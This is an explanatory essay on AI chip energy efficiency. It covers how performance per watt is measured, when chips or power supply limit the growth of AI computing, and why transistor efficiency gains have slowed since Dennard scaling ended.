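# Performance per watt and whether chips or power limit the growth of AI computing

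## What performance per watt measures and what it means for chips or power to be the limit

Performance per watt is the amount of computation a chip carries out for each unit of electrical power it draws. Training and running AI models requires specialised chips, which a handful of semiconductor companies make, and electricity, which reaches a data center through the grid or from generators on the site. Performance per watt determines how much power a given stock of chips needs and how much computing a given supply of power can support.

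The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI computing. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts (30 billion watts) in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State.

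### Operations, watts and joules

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP counts the operations done, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. Manufacturers' tables usually write FLOP/s as "FLOPS", which can cause confusion. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* puts training a recent leading language model at around 10²⁶ FLOP and a chatbot's reply to one prompt at around 10¹⁴ FLOP.

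Energy and power form a similar pair. The joule is an amount of energy, and the watt is a rate of one joule per second, so a 700-watt chip that runs for ten seconds uses 7,000 joules. Dividing a chip's speed by its power makes the seconds cancel:

FLOP/s per watt = (FLOP ÷ second) ÷ (joules ÷ second) = FLOP per joule

Speed per watt and work per joule are therefore the same number. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to finished output instead of raw arithmetic. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens per second that a data center gets from each watt are the inverse of the joules it uses per token, so halving the energy per token lets the same power supply serve twice as many tokens.

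### The H100 as a worked example

Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the chip that analysts most often use as a yardstick. In the 16-bit number format FP16 it can do 989 trillion operations per second, and its maximum sustained power is 700 watts:

989 × 10¹² FLOP/s ÷ 700 W ≈ 1.41 × 10¹² FLOP per joule

That agrees with the 1.4 trillion operations per joule in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At this rate, the 10²⁶ operations of a large training run would take about 7 × 10¹³ joules, or 20 gigawatt-hours, in the chips alone. A real run takes more energy because chips seldom sustain their top speed, and cooling and other equipment also use power.

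NVIDIA's specification table lists 1,979 trillion for FP16, with an asterisk, rather than 989 trillion. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* (2026), from a computing service at the University of Tübingen, reproduces the table and explains that the starred values are "with sparsity" and that the values without it are half as large. Sparsity here means that half the values in one of the two blocks of numbers being multiplied are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them. Most AI work does not have that pattern, so the "dense" figure, with nothing skipped, is the one to use. Dividing the starred number by 700 gives 2.8 trillion FLOP per joule, which is twice what the chip delivers on ordinary work.

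### The hardware behind the figure

The H100 is an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Accelerators include GPUs, which developed from graphics chips, and Google's TPUs. Factories make them on wafers, thin discs of silicon that are typically 300 mm across, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the policy institute IAPS. Factory output is often measured in wafers. The processor in an H100 covers 814 square millimeters, so a 300 mm wafer has room for at most 86 of them. The wafer's curved edge and manufacturing defects reduce the usable number further.

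A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing technology. Newer nodes generally fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into the same area, and each transistor uses less energy. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all leading AI chips, makes the H100 on a node called 4N. The H100 has 80 billion transistors.

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor. The H100's memory can deliver 3.35 trillion bytes per second. An FP16 number takes two bytes, so the memory can supply about 1.7 trillion numbers per second, while the processor can do 989 trillion operations per second. To run at full speed, the chip has to do nearly 600 operations for each number it fetches. With slower memory, it would have to do even more and would be idle more often. This is why a shortage of HBM can limit the supply of accelerators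 even when there are wafers to spare.

Rated power, also called thermal design power (TDP), is the maximum sustained power a chip's design allows. The electrical supply and cooling must be able to handle that much power. The H100 is rated at 700 watts, but operators can set a lower limit, and the actual draw varies with the workload.

A number format, finally, is the way a chip stores a number in bits. FP16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses eight. Formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and more computing, as Epoch AI explains in the notes to its hardware database, and AI developers have been moving to shorter ones. Shorter numbers also take less energy to process. The effect on performance per watt is large enough that a figure without its format says very little, as the H100's own specifications show:

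| Number format | Dense speed, trillion FLOP/s | Trillion FLOP per joule at 700 W |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 67 | 0.10 |
| TF32 | 495 | 0.71 |
| FP16 | 989 | 1.41 |
| FP8 | 1,979 | 2.83 |

The chip and its rated power are the same in every row, and the figure rises nearly thirtyfold from top to bottom.

Comparisons between chip generations are easy to get wrong when the number formats differ. In its white paper on the H100, NVIDIA advertises about six times the computing speed of the previous chip, the A100, but this compares the H100 using an 8-bit format (FP8) with the A100 using a 16-bit format (FP16). With both in FP16, the H100 is about three times as fast. Since rated power also rose from 400 to 700 watts, performance per watt improved by a factor of about 1.8. Counting the change of format would double that to 3.6. The larger figure is fair for developers whose models work well with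 8-bit arithmetic, but it overstates the gain for anyone who still needs 16 bits.

### The smaller of two quantities

The computing that an operator can run at any moment is the smaller of two quantities:

- what the installed chips can do: number of chips × FLOP/s per chip
- what the available power can drive: watts available to the chips × FLOP per joule

If the first quantity is smaller, the operator is chip-limited, so adding chips would increase the computing done, but adding only power would not. If the second is smaller, the operator is power-limited, and extra chips would sit idle.

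Suppose an operator owns 120,000 H100s and has 70 megawatts to run them. Each chip uses 700 watts, so the operator can run only 100,000 of them. The operator is power-limited, and 20,000 chips stand unused. Now suppose the operator replaces all 120,000 with a new model that is 50% more efficient. The result depends on whether the new model does the same work as an H100 on 467 watts or 50% more work on the same 700 watts.

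| | H100 | Same speed, 467 W | 1.5 × speed, 700 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed to run all 120,000 | 84 MW | 56 MW | 84 MW |
| Chips that can run on 70 MW | 100,000 | 120,000 | 100,000 |
| Total computing, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 99 | 119 | 148 |
| What is the limit | Power | Chips | Power |

With the 467-watt chip, the operator becomes chip-limited. Every chip runs and 14 megawatts go unused. Computing rises by only 20%, although efficiency rose by 50%, because a 20% gain was enough to power the idle chips and there were no more chips to use the rest. With the faster chip, computing rises by the full 50%, but the operator is as short of power as before because the chips' total capacity also rose by 50%. So a rise in efficiency relieves a shortage of power only to the extent that it exceeds the growth in the chips' total capacity, measured in FLOP/s rather than in number of chips.

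In the example, 70 megawatts are left for the chips after cooling and other uses, but estimates of this share for actual data centers differ. Ostrovsky puts it below half of a data center's power, while Chung and colleagues cite a range of 50 to 70%. The share also changes with the weather. *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers* (2026) notes that cooling can take much more power on summer days, so an operator who buys enough chips to use all the power available in January may have too many to run at full power in July. A power-limited operator doesn't have to leave chips switched off, however. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) treats the number of chips and the power each one gets as a joint choice, because more chips, each held below its maximum power, can do more in total on the same supply. This somewhat blurs the boundary between being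 limited by chips and being limited by power.

A single site and the whole industry can also face different limits. Chung and colleagues write that many AI data centers are power-constrained because new power sources take years to plan, approve and build. Epoch AI judges that high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025, and reports that leaders at most major AI companies want more chips than they can get. Both can be true, because a site with a fixed grid connection may not have enough power for another rack while its owner sends new chips to a different site that has enough. Power limits the industry as a whole only when chips sit unused because no site has the power to run them.

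Even then, the shortage may be partly a matter of price and delay. Ostrovsky notes that grid connections have been a bottleneck and that companies have responded by generating their own power on site, mostly from natural gas. Energy costs little compared with the chips it runs, so in Ostrovsky's view operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. This argument assumes there is time to add the power, so it applies less to an operator whose chips arrive well before its turbines.

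### Growth per year and doubling time

Whether chips or power run short over several years depends on growth rates, and sources give these in two forms: growth per year, or the time a quantity takes to double. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, then

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

and in the other direction g = 2^(1 ÷ doubling time), where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 40% a year means g = 1.4, and 0.693 ÷ 0.336 gives a doubling time of about 2.1 years. The familiar shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage gives 1.75 years here, which is noticeably too short. It works well only for growth of a few percent a year.

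Converting between annual growth rates and doubling times is worthwhile even when a source gives both. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year and double in efficiency about every 2.7 years. Those figures do not match, because doubling every 2.7 years is growth of 29% a year. Over five years, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5.4 at the faster rate and 3.6 at the slower one. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, based on FP16 figures, gives 40% a year and doubling every two years, which do match.

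Chip output, meaning the total computing capacity of the accelerators sold each quarter, has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to an October 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. At that rate, it doubles every 0.76 years, or about nine months.

The 1.4 and 2.5 figures aren't directly comparable, because the 1.4 describes leading chips over a long period and the 2.5 describes everything sold since 2024. They seem to support Epoch AI's conclusion that the industry is installing chips faster than efficiency gains can offset. But determining whether efficiency rises faster or slower than chip output requires figures that cover the same chips and years and count operations in the same number format.

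## How chip output and efficiency together set the demand for power

Chip output and efficiency combine by division. Suppose the accelerators sold in one year can do C FLOP/s in total and average E FLOP/s per watt. Running them all at full speed then takes

power needed = C ÷ E

and from one year to the next

growth of power needed = growth of chip output ÷ growth of efficiency

If output grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency grows 1.4-fold, each year's chips need 2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times as much power as the previous year's. Power demand would stay constant only if efficiency also grew 2.5-fold a year.

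In *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) use the same relation to express a year's electricity use as computation multiplied by joules per FLOP. They call a future "efficiency-dominant" if efficiency gains hold electricity use down, and "demand-dominant" if growth in computing outweighs those gains.

Their joules per FLOP include cooling, networking and storage, which C ÷ E leaves out. To add these, Epoch AI multiplies the rated power of all chips sold by a facility overhead of 2.5, though the overhead is roughly two on its *AI Chip Sales* page. Using 2.5 instead of two raises the total by about a quarter but does not change its growth rate, because a constant overhead cancels out.

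Older chips also need power. With steady growth, the whole fleet's power use eventually grows at the same rate as the power use of each year's new chips, but older chips account for a larger share of the fleet's power use than of its computing. At the growth rates above, and with no retirements, chips sold in the latest two years would provide 84% of the fleet's computing and use 69% of its power.

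### Why the speed of the chips cancels out

Chip output is the number of chips times the FLOP/s of each, and performance per watt is the FLOP/s of each chip divided by its watts. Putting these into the relation gives

power needed = (chips × FLOP/s per chip) ÷ (FLOP/s per chip ÷ watts per chip) = chips × watts per chip

Chip speed does not directly affect the power needed, so the operator with 70 megawatts was just as short of power after switching to faster 700-watt chips. The power needed falls only if each chip draws fewer watts or buyers take fewer chips. Faster chips might lead buyers to take fewer, but that depends on how much more computing they want.

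Google's TPUs show how far power can rise even while efficiency improves. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares five generations of "pods", the groups of TPUs that Google wires together into one supercomputer. Between 2017 and 2025, a pod's peak computing performance rose 3,600-fold and its performance per watt rose 29.3-fold, so its rated power rose 3,600 ÷ 29.3 ≈ 123-fold. The number of chips in a pod rose 36-fold, from 256 to 9,216, so rated power per chip rose about 3.4-fold.

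The 3,600-fold figure compares 16-bit arithmetic on the oldest TPU with 8-bit arithmetic on the newest. Counting 16-bit operations for both would halve the growth in computing and in efficiency, so power would still grow 123-fold. The number format also cancels out of the power calculation, provided that output and efficiency use the same format.

Efficiency rose most between TPU v5p and Ironwood, the latest in Google's series. Performance per watt increased 5.6-fold in two years, but a pod's rated power still rose by 84%, with only 3% more chips. Each Ironwood chip is ten times as fast as a v5p in 8-bit arithmetic and draws about 1.8 times the power.

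*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar pattern across the industry's leading systems from 2019 to 2025. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, and power doubled yearly, so watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, rose by roughly a quarter each year. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in performance by the 1.34-fold growth in efficiency gives 1.9-fold growth in power, close to the reported doubling. This is a weak test of the relation, because Pilz and colleagues calculated efficiency from the same power figures, which they estimated from the number and type of chips where owners had not published them. The separate growth rates for chip numbers and chip speed are more informative.

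### Counting wafers instead of chips

Watts per chip can mislead when the contents of a "chip" change. Nvidia's B300 has a maximum power of 1,400 watts, twice that of the H100. But according to notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood, each B300 package contains two processors, both about as large as chipmaking equipment can print in one piece. The H100 has one processor of nearly that size, so both draw about 700 watts for each large piece of silicon. Replacing H100s with the same number of B300s doubles the power a buyer needs, but switching a factory's wafers from H100s to B300s hardly changes the power its output will need.

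If factory capacity is what limits chip output, the more useful form of the relation is therefore

power needed = wafers × watts per wafer

Watts per wafer is a chip's rated power times the number of working chips a wafer yields. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers used from the number of chips sold, allowing for processors that fail testing and packages that fail in assembly. It estimates that 50 to 85% of processors typically pass on advanced nodes. With the same chip design, raising that share from 50% to 85% would increase both the number of chips per wafer and their total power demand 1.7 times.

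Rubin is the Nvidia chip generation after Blackwell. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that filling one gigawatt of data center capacity with Rubin chips takes about 55,000 wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometer node, plus other wafers for memory and supporting parts. That is about 18 kilowatts of data center power per 3-nanometer wafer. Using another 10,000 of these wafers a month for Rubin would therefore require about 2.2 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

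Patel extends the calculation to the machines that print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Producing a gigawatt of Rubin capacity a year takes about 3.5 of these machines. Patel expects about 700 to be in use by the end of the decade, enough for 200 gigawatts a year if they all worked on AI chips, which they won't. That figure limits the power new chips can require, but it is a poor measure of how much computing they can do. If a later chip did twice the work per wafer with the same power, the machines could supply twice the computing and the limit would still be 200 gigawatts.

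Watts per wafer also depends partly on design choices, which can come late in development. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*, Nvidia raised Rubin's rated power from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts shortly before launch to get higher clock speeds and faster memory. The same number of Rubin chips would need 28% more power. Nvidia also made a lower-power version of its B200, the B100, which is limited to 700 watts. Lockwood explains that server makers could fit the B100 into machines designed for the H100 without reworking the power supply or cooling. Replacing each H100 with a B100 increases computing capacity without raising the chips' rated power.

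### What efficiency does in each state

For a chip-limited operator, a more efficient chip of the same speed saves electricity but adds no computing. The saving is small next to the cost of the chips. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) puts US industrial electricity at about 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a gigawatt drawn all year costs $610 million to $700 million. Renting a gigawatt of AI computing costs $10 billion to $13 billion a year, according to figures in Patel's interview. If efficiency rose 1.4-fold with no change in speed, the electricity bill would fall by 29%, or about $175 million to $200 million, which is at most 2% of the rent.

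A chip-limited operator also has good reason to keep inefficient chips running, since switching one off loses computing it can't replace. Patel reports that some AI labs have agreed to rent H100s for two to three years at as much as $2.40 an hour, although an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years. If newer chips were available without limit, Patel argues, their better performance for the price would push the rent of an H100 down towards $1 an hour and then $0.70. Because newer chips are scarce, the rent depends on what the H100 can earn, which has gone up as models have improved.

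The argument explains why old chips stay in use, but the rental price is weaker evidence that chips in particular are scarce. The rent for an H100 also covers the powered space it runs in, so a high rent could reflect a shortage of either. If owners began to scrap working H100s to free power for newer chips, that would be stronger evidence of a power shortage, because it makes sense only when power is the tighter limit.

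When power is the limit, efficiency adds computing directly:

growth of computing = growth of power × growth of fleet efficiency

Fleet efficiency is the total FLOP/s of all running chips divided by their total watts. It usually rises more slowly than the efficiency of new chips because the average still includes older ones. For example, an operator with 100 megawatts of H100s might obtain another 40 megawatts for chips and use it all for B200s. Lockwood lists the B200 at 2,250 trillion dense FP16 operations per second when set to 1,000 watts, which makes it about 1.6 times as efficient as the H100.

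| | H100s only | B200s added | All H100s replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for chips | 100 MW | 140 MW | 140 MW |
| B200s needed | 0 | 40,000 | 140,000 |
| Total computing, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 141 | 231 | 315 |
| Fleet efficiency, trillion FLOP per joule | 1.41 | 1.65 | 2.25 |

Adding B200s raises fleet efficiency by only 17%, so computing grows 1.4 × 1.17 ≈ 1.64-fold. Replacing the H100s as well gives the full efficiency gain, and computing grows 2.2-fold. But this takes 100,000 more B200s, so only an operator who can get plenty of chips can do it.

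When power is the limit, the value of a watt depends on how much computing the best available chip can do with it, so buyers rank chips by performance per watt. Jouppi and colleagues write that performance per watt now matters more than performance per dollar of total ownership cost, because electricity for new data centers has become hard to secure.

### When power would become the limit

Suppose that this year's new power is more than enough for this year's chips, but that the power needed by each year's chips grows faster than the new power each year brings. The date at which the two meet follows from their starting ratio and their growth rates. Let h be the new power available this year divided by the power that this year's chips need. If g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor, the power needed after t years has grown by a factor of e^(g_demand × t) and the new power by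 e^(g_supply × t). The two are equal when

h × e^(g_supply × t) = e^(g_demand × t)

which gives

t = ln h ÷ (g_demand − g_supply)

g_demand is the logarithm of output growth minus the logarithm of efficiency growth. If h is above 1 and g_demand is no larger than g_supply, demand for power never reaches supply and chips remain the limit.

The numbers that follow are illustrative. Let h be 1.5, so that new power exceeds this year's need by half, and let the new power grow 1.4-fold a year. Chip output grows 2.5-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold. Then

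t = ln 1.5 ÷ (ln 2.5 − ln 1.4 − ln 1.4) = 0.405 ÷ 0.243 ≈ 1.7 years

If efficiency grows 1.7-fold instead and chip output still grows 2.5-fold, the denominator shrinks to 0.049 and the date moves to about 8 years away. This modest increase in efficiency growth appears to delay the date by more than six years.

Whether raising efficiency growth from 1.4-fold to 1.7-fold a year slows the growth in power demand depends on how designers use the extra efficiency. Holding output growth at 2.5-fold a year assumes that chips get no faster than they otherwise would and draw less power instead. If factories make the same number of chips and designers use the extra efficiency to make them faster, output grows 2.5 × 1.7 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.0-fold a year. Power demand then grows as fast as it did when efficiency grew 1.4-fold a year.

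| Yearly growth factor | Efficiency 1.4× | Efficiency 1.7×, lower-power chips | Efficiency 1.7×, faster chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| FLOP/s per chip | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.70 |
| Watts per chip | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Chip output | 2.50 | 2.50 | 3.04 |
| Power needed | 1.79 | 1.47 | 1.79 |
| Years until power is the limit | 1.7 | 8.2 | 1.7 |

To get the eight years with the same number of chips, designers would have to cut watts per chip by 18% every year, but watts per chip have risen in Nvidia's and Google's recent chips. Alternatively, watts per chip could stay constant while the number of chips grew only 1.47-fold, which would mean slower growth in factory output.

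The faster chips provide more computing but don't change the date when power becomes the limit. By that date, yearly chip output is 38% higher than it would have been with efficiency growing 1.4-fold. Afterward, the computing that each year's new power can support grows 2.4-fold a year instead of 2.0-fold.

The eight-year figure is also sensitive to the assumed growth in new power, because its denominator is a small difference between two larger numbers. If new power grows 1.35-fold a year rather than 1.4-fold, the figure falls to less than five years, and if it grows 1.45-fold, the figure rises to almost 29. The same changes would move the 1.7-year figure only to 1.5 or 1.9. The results also depend on the starting ratio, h. If h compares the power of whole facilities and the true overhead is 2 rather than 2.5, each chip needs a fifth less power, h rises from 1.5 to about 1.9, and the 1.7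 years become 2.6.

All these dates assume constant growth rates, but neither efficiency nor power grows steadily in practice. The performance per watt of Google's pods rose by only 6% between TPU v4 and TPU v5p, before a 5.6-fold jump to Ironwood. In Kim and colleagues' US scenarios, which run to mid-century, the date when demand outweighs efficiency can shift by decades, depending on whether efficiency improves quickly and then stalls or improves slowly and keeps going. Supply can also respond to a shortage. Patel says a chip factory takes two to three years to build and a data center less than one, so power and buildings can catch up faster than chip production. If so, power would be added faster as the limit approached, and the limit would be reached later.

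The formula also treats the world as one market in which any chip can go wherever there is power. The listed simplifications of a teaching model from a Stanford course include this one, since energy constraints vary widely by region and several shortages can each partly limit growth. With h at 1.5 overall, some regions may already be short of power. The calculation also assumes that every chip draws its rated power, although operators can run more chips at lower power each.

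Finally, the formula does not account for stockpiles of chips or power. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory, at the end of 2025. At 700 watts each, they would draw about half a gigawatt. Nvidia was probably waiting for permission to export them to China, so the stockpile is not evidence of a power shortage.

Spare power capacity carries over more easily than chips do, because a grid connection or turbine left idle this year can still be used the next. In the example with efficiency growing 1.4-fold, operators build up unused capacity for the first 1.7 years. If they could keep all of it and use it later, power would become the limit after about 2.8 years.

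## Why transistors improve efficiency more slowly than before

For about five decades, computers doubled the work they did per joule roughly every year and a half. Around 2000 the doubling time lengthened to more than two and a half years, mainly because chipmakers largely had to stop lowering voltage as they made transistors smaller in the early 2000s.

### The energy of one switch

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control electrode, the gate, is high enough. Gates and wires store electric charge, so a signal changes only after current has filled or emptied them. Their capacitance, C, is the charge they hold per volt. Raising them to a supply voltage V takes a charge of C × V, and the supply delivers that charge at V volts, which makes C × V² joules. Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame show where this energy goes. Half turns into heat during charging, and the other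 half turns into heat when the circuit discharges. So

energy per cycle = C × V²

power = α × f × C × V²

where f is the number of clock ticks per second and α is the average number of full cycles per tick.

Voltage matters most because switching energy is proportional to its square. Cutting capacitance by 30% saves 30% of the energy, while cutting voltage by 30% saves 51%. Clock speed affects power but not the energy used per cycle, so a slower clock makes switching more efficient only if the circuit can then run at a lower voltage.

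### Dennard scaling

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when a designer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ:

1. The area that stores charge shrinks by κ² and the insulating layer gets thinner by κ. Capacitance depends on area divided by thickness, so it falls by κ.
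2. The energy of a switch, C × V², falls by κ × κ² = κ³.
3. The transistor's resistance stays the same while its capacitance falls, so it can switch κ times as fast.
4. Power per transistor is energy per switch times switches per second, so it falls by κ³ ÷ κ = κ².
5. Each transistor also takes up κ² less area, so power per unit of area stays constant.

Chipmakers have traditionally aimed to shrink dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size in each generation, because that halves the area of each transistor. Here κ is 1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43, and the energy per switch falls to 0.7³ ≈ 0.34 of its previous value. A chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.43 times as often, so it does 2.9 times the work on the same power.

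Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by building transistors scaled down by κ = 5. When they divided the voltage and current scales by five, the small transistor's current-voltage curves nearly matched the large one's. Under the rules, switching the small transistor takes 1/125 as much energy.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

The industry followed this recipe only part of the time. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) shows that microprocessors stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. Chipmakers could keep the voltage constant because they were moving to CMOS, a type of circuit that used about a tenth of the power of the previous one. After that, voltage fell in step with transistor size until the 130-nanometer node in the early 2000s. The decline slowed one node earlier in the fastest microprocessors.

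The obstacle was leakage, the current that still flows through a transistor when its gate voltage is below the threshold at which it counts as on. Leakage shrinks exponentially as the gate voltage drops further below the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size. Dennard and colleagues noted in 1974 that this property doesn't scale. Dividing the absolute temperature by κ would have restored the scaling pattern, but it would have disrupted other parts of the scheme, and few customers want a computer that works only at very low temperatures.

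A transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. To lower the supply without losing speed, designers must also lower the threshold, which increases leakage. Figures in Horowitz and colleagues imply that leakage rises tenfold for every 80-millivolt drop in the threshold. One of their optimised 90-nanometer circuits has a 1-volt supply and a threshold of about 180 millivolts. A further 0.7× shrink under Dennard's rules would lower the threshold to about 127 millivolts and make each transistor leak nearly five times as much. With twice as many transistors in the same area and 0.7 times the voltage, leakage power per unit of area would rise about sevenfold. Leakage in a well-optimised design was already around 30% of switching power, so it would grow to about twice the switching power.

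Lowering the supply voltage without lowering the threshold voltage saves energy but slows the chip. Designers therefore choose the supply and threshold voltages that minimize total energy at the speed they want. *Getting Gigascale Chips* (2003) reported that leakage was already approaching half of total power, the point beyond which lowering the supply voltage no longer makes sense.

Chips also could not give off much more heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power per unit of area had risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, mainly because designers had doubled clock speeds each generation instead of raising them 1.43-fold.

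### What a shrink still brings

Smaller transistors still have less capacitance. If the voltage and clock speed stay fixed, a 0.7× shrink cuts the energy used each time a transistor switches by 30%, instead of the 66% it would cut if the voltage also fell to 0.7×.

| After a 0.7× shrink | Voltage also × 0.7 | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
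| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Power per unit of area | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| Switches per joule | 2.9 | 1.43 |

With the voltage fixed, a chip of the same size needs 43% more power even at the old clock speed. To avoid this, Horowitz and colleagues suggest lowering the voltage more slowly than before, keeping more of the chip idle at any moment, or making chips smaller. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) also revises the scaling rules, projecting further shrinking at a constant supply voltage.

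TSMC publishes how much less power a circuit uses on each new node than on an older one at the same speed. The table combines figures from two of TSMC's technology pages (TSMC and TSMC), AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines 2nm Plans* and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Cutting power by a fraction s at the same speed multiplies performance per watt by 1 ÷ (1 − s).

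| Node | Compared with | Power saving at the same speed | Efficiency gain | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | 55% | 2.22× | 2018 |
| N5 | N7 | 30% | 1.43× | 2020 |
| N3E | N5 | 34% | 1.52× | 2023 |
| N2 | N3E | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43× | 2025 |
| N2P | N3E | 36% | 1.56× | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 15–20% | 1.18–1.25× | Late 2026 or 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 8–10% | 1.09–1.11× | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 25–30% | 1.33–1.43× | 2028 |

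From N5 to N2, the gains compound to a factor of 2.0 to 2.2 over five years, or 15 to 17% a year. From N2 to A14, they slow to 10 to 13% a year, a rate that doubles efficiency every six to seven years. Two more nodes, A13 and A12, should follow in 2029. TSMC (2026) says A13 will take 6% less area than A14 but gives no figure for power, and it has published no figures for A12, the successor to A16 for data center chips. The timing of A16 is slightly uncertain, as Tom's Hardware expects volume production in 2027, while Hwang (2026) reported in August in the Korean outlet iNews24 that it would start in the fourth quarter of 2026.

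Shrinking now accounts for only part of these savings. N2P fits 1.2 times as much logic into the same area as N3E, whereas a full 0.7× shrink would fit twice as much. A shrink this small would raise efficiency only about 1.1-fold through lower capacitance, so most of the 1.56-fold gain must come from elsewhere. One likely source is the N2 family's new nanosheet transistor, whose gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. This gives the gate better control over leakage, and AnandTech quotes TSMC as saying nanosheets work at a lower minimum voltage.

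A16 addresses a problem that Dennard and colleagues listed in 1974. As wires get thinner, their resistance rises, and a growing share of the supply voltage is lost on the way to the transistors. The 1974 paper recommended wider power lines. A16 moves the power lines to the back of the chip, where they don't take up space needed for signal wires.

The savings in the table apply only if designers keep the speed the same. TSMC says N2P can either use 36% less power at the same speed or run 18% faster at the same power. A designer who chooses the extra speed improves efficiency by a factor of 1.18 instead of 1.56, because faster switching needs a higher voltage. Accelerator designers often want both lower power and more speed, so their efficiency gain falls somewhere in between. According to TrendForce, which cites Reuters, a TSMC executive said in May 2026 that customers increasingly want faster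 chips that use little extra power. The figures are also TSMC's own targets, often worded as "up to", and they cover the processor's circuits but not the high-bandwidth memory beside them.

### Koomey's law

The long record of computer efficiency comes mainly from the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. Koomey (2010), in *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time*, measured efficiency by dividing the number of computations a machine does in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it uses in that hour. The performance figures came from a history of computing by the economist William Nordhaus, extended with benchmarks for newer machines. The power figures came from published measurements and from old computers that Koomey and others ran and metered.

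ENIAC, completed in 1946, did a few hundred calculations per second on 150 kilowatts, according to MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011), so each calculation took several hundred joules. From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled about every 1.57 years, a trend known as Koomey's law.

Dennard scaling can't explain the whole trend, because efficiency was already rising at a similar pace when computers used vacuum tubes. Koomey's more general explanation is that engineers made both tubes and transistors faster by shrinking them and reducing their capacitance, which also saves energy.

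Moore's law describes growth in the number of components on a chip. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years. Fitting more transistors on a chip doesn't by itself reduce the energy used per computation. At a fixed voltage, shrinking transistors to 0.7 times their previous dimensions still doubles the number that fit in an area, in line with Moore's law, but raises efficiency only 1.43-fold.

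The slowdown was already present in Koomey's original data. Koomey's *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* uses the same data and finds that efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. The first analysis missed the slowdown because it fitted a single line to more than six decades of data, and the line fitted very well, with an R² of 0.98. From 2000 to 2009, the slower rate leaves efficiency about five times lower than the faster rate would, a gap that is hard to see on a graph spanning more than ten powers of ten. Data from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 lie almost exactly on the slower trend.

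| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 years | 56% | 83-fold |
| 2.6 years | 31% | 14-fold |

A 2.6-year doubling time is still faster than shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would achieve. If a new node arrived every two years and each multiplied efficiency by 1.43, efficiency would double only every 3.9 years. Some of the difference probably came from voltages that were still falling slowly, and some from changes in chip design.

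### Efficiency in typical use

Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of AMD argued in Electronic Design in 2016 that peak efficiency is the wrong measure for most computers because they run at full output only 1 to 2% of the time. They defined typical-use efficiency as a machine's maximum computing output divided by its average power over a year. The typical-use efficiency of AMD's notebook chips doubled about every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016, close to the old pace. For servers, typical-use efficiency also doubled every 1.7 years from 2009 to 2016, while efficiency at peak output doubled every 2.9 years.

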